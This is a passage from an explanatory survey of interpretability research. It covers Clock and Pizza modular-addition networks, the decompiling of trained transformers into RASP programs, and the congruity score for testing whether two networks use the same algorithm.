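An experimenter could test this by swapping inputs between two pairs with the same sum, such as 10, 10 and 25, 54. A Clock should have the same internal value for both pairs at frequency 1. The experimenter would run the network on 10, 10, but give the frequency-1 neurons the first-layer inputs they receive on 25, 54, and measure the score for 20. If these neurons receive only the angle of the sum, the score should stay the same. If they receive the Pizza's midpoint, their contribution should almost disappear, because 25 and 54 are nearly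 opposite on the circle at frequency 1. For a network without a circle at that frequency, the experimenter would replace 25, 54 with a pair whose numbers are nearly opposite at a frequency the network does use, and choose the other pair to match its sum.

Current evidence favours a shared geometry at the start of the MLP. The original evidence that the two kinds of network differ in their scores and in their response to ablation still stands. The dispute is therefore partly factual, about how the ordinary network gets from a disc to its scores, and partly about whether that difference is large enough to count as a separate algorithm.

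### Turning trained networks into programs

Researchers argued for years about modular addition, a task with a known mathematical structure. They cannot spend years on every pair of runs, so an automatic comparison would be very useful. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a method that converts a trained transformer into a short program, so experimenters can compare programs instead of weights.

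The method first translates the whole network into a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. "Select" determines where a head attends, "aggregate" collects information from those positions, an element-wise operation corresponds to an MLP, and "project" produces scores for the next token. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations.

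The result is usually too long to read. A one-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network for the same task becomes 16,201,616 lines.

The method then prunes the program by learning which connections it can replace with constants while keeping the output close to the original. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position". The two networks trained to find the most frequent symbol yield equivalent three-line programs, although one network has four times as many layers as the other. Each program counts how often each symbol occurs and gives the most common one the highest score.

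Huang and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90% of test inputs, its output matches the network's at every position that counted in training. The networks trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the test inputs had up to 150, so the program has to reproduce the network's errors on longer inputs as well as its correct answers.

To see how much the program depends on the seed, they trained ten networks for each of eight tasks. They counted a network as generalising to longer inputs if it was more than 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The table gives the number of distinct graphs (the connections left after pruning) and distinct programs among the networks that yielded a program.

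| Task | Generalised in length | Program extracted | Distinct graphs | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority problems | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, each pair of neighbours unique | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
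| Copying, each symbol unique | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The number of solutions here depends heavily on the rule for sameness. The most-frequent-symbol task has seven solutions if the experimenter compares graphs and one if they compare programs, partly because a program does not specify which heads or layers perform the computation. But the majority networks had only one layer with one head, so their six graphs must differ in other connections, and the later simplification removed those differences.

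Ten sorting networks had the same connections but ran two programs, which differed in at least one operation. These networks had only one attention layer, so they could not have learned the two-stage algorithm that Gatmiry and colleagues found. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many algorithms deeper networks learn.

Distinct programs may also differ only slightly, and counting them gives a small change in one operation the same weight as an entirely different method. Huang and colleagues say that programs from different seeds are often similar. They compared the numbers in corresponding operations when networks had the same graph. The average correlation was at least 0.94 in three of the four tasks for which they report it, but only 0.67 for copying in reverse.

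The extraction process itself adds variation, as do other searches for explanations of a single network. Huang and colleagues pruned each of 21 networks several times, with different penalties for program length, and kept the results that passed the 90% threshold. In 17 networks, every graph either contained the published one or was part of it, but every attempt gave the published program in only ten networks.

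In the other 11, one network could therefore yield at least two programs. For instance, some of the four programs for copying unique pairs might come from pruning rather than from the seeds. The check deliberately varied the pruning penalty, so it may overstate the variation in the seed comparison. Pruning each of the ten networks several times would show whether programs differ more between seeds than within a single network.

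The 90% threshold can also hide important differences. The method tests random inputs, so a program could pass without reproducing a rare failure, such as the single-stage sorters' failure on consecutive numbers. The method could even assign the same program to two networks that differ only on inputs the program gets wrong.

Finally, the method gives no answer for many networks. It extracted no program from 24 of the 80 networks in the seed experiment, and those may be the ones with unusual solutions. Extraction also failed on parity, where even the best network was only 63% accurate on the longest inputs.

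Huang and colleagues suggest that networks that do not generalise have more tangled mechanisms that no short program can describe. This is plausible, but failing to extract a program does not prove it. Extraction also failed for five of 14 networks that generalised well on formal languages (sets of strings that follow fixed rules), apparently because no linear operation could replace their layer normalisation. When extraction fails, experimenters should report the network as unclassified, since it may contain a simple algorithm that the method missed.

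### Comparing networks without interpreting them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what that algorithm is. The test is based on the idea that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, the experimenter can only sample a few such networks.

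The experimenter makes altered copies of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, so the copies should all use the original algorithm. The experimenter measures how well a linear map can convert the activations of one network into those of another, in both directions. If a network is reliably closer by this measure to its own copies than to the other network, the two probably use different algorithms. If it is closer to its own copies only half the time, the test can't tell the networks apart.

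Sun and Toneva combine the results into a score called congruity. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which the first network is closer to its own copy than to the other network, and p₂ the same share for the second network. The score is

1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If both shares are 0.5, the score is 1. If both are 0.7, it is 0.6, and if both are 1, it is 0.

The formula can give a misleading score when the shares are unequal. Suppose the first network's copies hardly differ from it, while the second network's copies vary widely. Then p₁ could be 1 and p₂ 0, which also gives a perfect score of 1, even though the first network is always closer to its own copy. Experimenters can avoid this by reporting both shares.

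For a task with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two detect duplicates by counting. They compiled each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The test therefore distinguished both individual algorithms and broad families of them, which helps when researchers disagree about how much detail matters.

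The researchers also tested language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This pattern agrees with the earlier studies and holds across models of very different sizes, although two pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models scored unexpectedly high, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

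Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2 had a congruity of 0.48 between predicting ordinary text and naming parts of speech, slightly more than the average between two sorting programs. Few people would conclude that these tasks have more in common than two ways of sorting. Scores are probably comparable only within a single task and set-up.

To make valid copies for the test, the experimenter must also already know which components matter, because a mistake in finding the circuit can produce copies that use a different algorithm. The theory behind the test assumes that the two networks give similar outputs and that their activations reveal the relevant differences between circuits. Its guarantees become weaker when an algorithm can be implemented in many ways, so a description as broad as the approximate Chinese Remainder procedure would be especially hard to test.

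Sun and Toneva built the permutation-checking networks from known programs, so those networks do not show how well the test works across ordinary seeds. The sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained would be a harder case. An experimenter could classify them by removing the second attention layer, then check whether congruity is high within each class and low between the two classes.

The test would probably be less reliable for modular addition, where it could make two networks that learned the same algorithm appear to have learned different ones. Two Pizza networks often use different frequencies, and a linear map cannot turn a circle at frequency 17 into one at frequency 3. The altered copies keep the original's frequencies, so each network would look much closer to its own copies than to the other network. McCracken and colleagues avoid this problem by relabelling the numbers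 separately for each frequency, so that every circle has frequency 1, but they could do this only because they already knew that the networks used circles.
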